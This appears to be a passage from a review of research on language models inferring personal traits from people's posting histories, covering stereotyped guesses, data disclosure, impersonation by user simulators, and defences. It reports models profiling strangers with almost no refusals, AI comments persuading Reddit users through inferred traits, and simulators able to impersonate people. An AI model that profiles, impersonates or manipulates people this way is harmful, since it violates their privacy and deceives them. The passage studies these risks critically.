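Stereotyped guesses are another harm that researchers have shown in experiments. They repeatedly misjudge people who don't fit the stereotype, whereas random mistakes are spread across everyone in a dataset.

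Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 attempts, and its average confidence across all three answers was 88%. Claude Fable 5 attributed it correctly in 33 of 36 attempts. When models had to estimate the age without a list of options, even Fable was right only 26% of the time.

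Lee chose these texts because they defied the stereotype, and three texts cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Formal writing may often be a reasonable clue to age. The experiment does show that some models rely on this clue with great confidence even when it is misleading, and that results vary greatly between models.

In the study of invented users, about a tenth of all claims relied on stereotypes about the person's job or background. Models made more unsupported claims overall about users who fitted a stereotype (45%) than about those who defied one (37%). Models may therefore invent more about people who seem typical and overlook the ways other people differ.

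Models also make some uneven errors on real accounts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the Twitter usernames of 1,384 people who had described themselves in a survey. GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. In a separate test with dummy accounts, models guessed even about suspended accounts, which showed only a name and picture.

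Software that tries to identify the author of a text can also harm people by naming the wrong person. Wyss (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, removed the real author from the list of suspects, so the software had to choose someone else. It tended to choose people who shared a demographic characteristic with the author, such as gender, age or native language. In a real investigation, the risk of a false accusation would fall mostly on people who resemble the author in these ways.

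### Disclosure to annotators and model providers

These tests are known to expose posting histories to strangers. For *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, published in June 2026, researchers paid 360 people to read users' histories and pick the real reply from a pair. Some histories were conversations with AI assistants from a research project that people had joined, and others were public Reddit comments.

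To protect the people in PersonalReddit, Staab and colleagues did not let contract workers label it. But they gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google access to all their data so that the companies could examine the problem before publication. Warning the companies was responsible, though the invented examples might have been enough to demonstrate the risk.

The claim that this kind of disclosure harms posters rests so far on argument alone. None of these papers reports that an annotator recognised someone or that a provider misused the comments. The text was already public, so the annotators mainly gained a convenient compilation of it. That compilation may matter little if it contains a few remarks about films, but it could matter a great deal if the poster has written about an abusive marriage and an annotator happens to know them.

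### Imitation of a person

Experiments show that models can imitate people well enough to convince strangers. In the study with 360 judges, the best simulator had only eight billion parameters. The judges chose its reply over the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit. They had read only a sample of each person's writing, so a friend might have picked the real reply more often.

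A convincing reply may also express an opinion the person doesn't hold, which makes imitation more worrying. The researchers acknowledge that their model is "by construction well suited to impersonation" and could help people commit fraud or fabricate messages. They think the benefits outweigh the risks and recommend watermarks and better detection, but watermarks would do little to stop a fraudster who trained a simulator without them.

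Casoria and Romano describe real attacks in which people profiled their targets on social media and then posed as recruiters or journalists. The attackers mostly used fake identities rather than imitating a particular person's writing style. No one appears to have documented a case of someone using a benchmark-trained simulator to impersonate a person in its dataset.

### Better tools for profiling

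Tools that infer traits can help people influence or deceive others. In the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, the AI comments won 137 awards for changing someone's view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The version that used traits inferred from people's posting histories was the most persuasive. Casoria and Romano's system used people's profiles to predict, better than chance, which personalised approaches they would prefer. The researchers treat this as an indirect sign of how vulnerable someone would be to a tailored scam, since they did not try to deceive anyone.

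People have argued that benchmarks help improve these tools, but nobody seems to have measured how much they contribute. A public ranking can help a scammer choose a model, and a released dataset can help someone train a new one. General improvements in language models have probably mattered far more, because Staab and colleagues got their results from ordinary commercial models without special training.

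### People posting less

This research also argues, but does not show, that profiling makes people post less. Chen and colleagues write of a "chilling effect", but they analysed what people said about AI profiling and did not measure whether anyone posted less. The evidence from *The Neighborhood* likewise covers only what participants expected to do.

A proper test would compare people's posts before and after they learned about profiling with those of a similar group who hadn't been told. It should also separate people who leave out their employer's name from people who stop asking for help, because leaving out a few details might be sensible protection, but no longer asking for help would harm both them and their forums.

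### What the tests have revealed

Researchers who run these tests argue that the tests expose an existing danger. Du and colleagues say that attackers would probably discover similar methods anyway, so withholding the research would leave defenders at a disadvantage. They told five AI companies, Reddit and Twitter about their findings in December 2024, and proposed giving users more control over who can see their past activity.

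Good evidence supports this defence. Tests on PersonalReddit showed that a common way of protecting text was much weaker than it looked. After a commercial tool removed every location it detected, GPT-4 could still infer where people lived 55% of the time, compared with 86% before. Checking only for place names would have missed this. The tool cut accuracy by 41 percentage points for traits that had been easy to spot, but by only 8 for the hardest ones.

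More recent work comes closer to helping individual posters. GraphProfiler traces each guess back to particular comments, typically about 3% of a Reddit user's history. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose traits GraphProfiler had guessed correctly and deleted the comments it had cited. It could still guess 73% of the traits, compared with 88% after they deleted the same number of comments at random. A tool like this could show people which comments to edit first, but these results show that editing a few comments often won't be enough.

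Public attention to the problem has not stopped models from profiling people. When tested in 2023, models from Meta and OpenAI refused none of the requests to profile people, Anthropic's refused 3% and Google's refused 11%. Two years later, Alizadeh and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o3 and a version of Llama 3 never refused to look up an account and guess its owner's traits.

The defence is strong for a test of whether editing comments protects people, but much weaker for a general ranking of user simulators, which is not designed to protect anyone. Now that the basic danger is well known, another demonstration on people who haven't agreed to it needs a better reason than raising awareness, particularly since researchers can already use invented people, such as those in SynthPAI, to find out which models are best at guessing traits.

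### What a test adds to the danger

Anyone can already give a public posting history to a commercial model and ask for a profile, and refusing to run a benchmark would not change that. If a team keeps the histories secure, publishes only average scores and deletes the model's guesses about individuals, it probably adds very little to the danger any one person faces. Most of the remaining risk comes from the extra copies of the histories and from the annotators and companies that see them.

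The study by Alizadeh and colleagues comes close to this. The participants had voluntarily given their usernames and reported their age, gender, class and politics in a 2018 survey. A researcher who already held the survey data ran the models and replaced the usernames with codes before sharing the results with the rest of the team. Alizadeh and colleagues argue that the guesses added no new information because the true answers were already known. This is largely persuasive, but a wrong guess is still a new statement about someone, and the participants had not agreed to have a language model look up their accounts.

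If a team publishes a label for each person, the argument that models can infer these traits anyway becomes much weaker. Someone who wants to profile a stranger normally has to choose a target first, but a labelled dataset lets them start from a trait and find everyone marked as depressed or deeply in debt. If the dataset also includes people's comments verbatim, they may be able to find a person's account by searching for the text.

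Publication can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. A benchmark label is supposed to be the right answer, and later teams may train models to reproduce it. Someone who filtered the imaginary dataset of 10,000 people for the illness would get a list of 585 people, 495 of whom would not have it.
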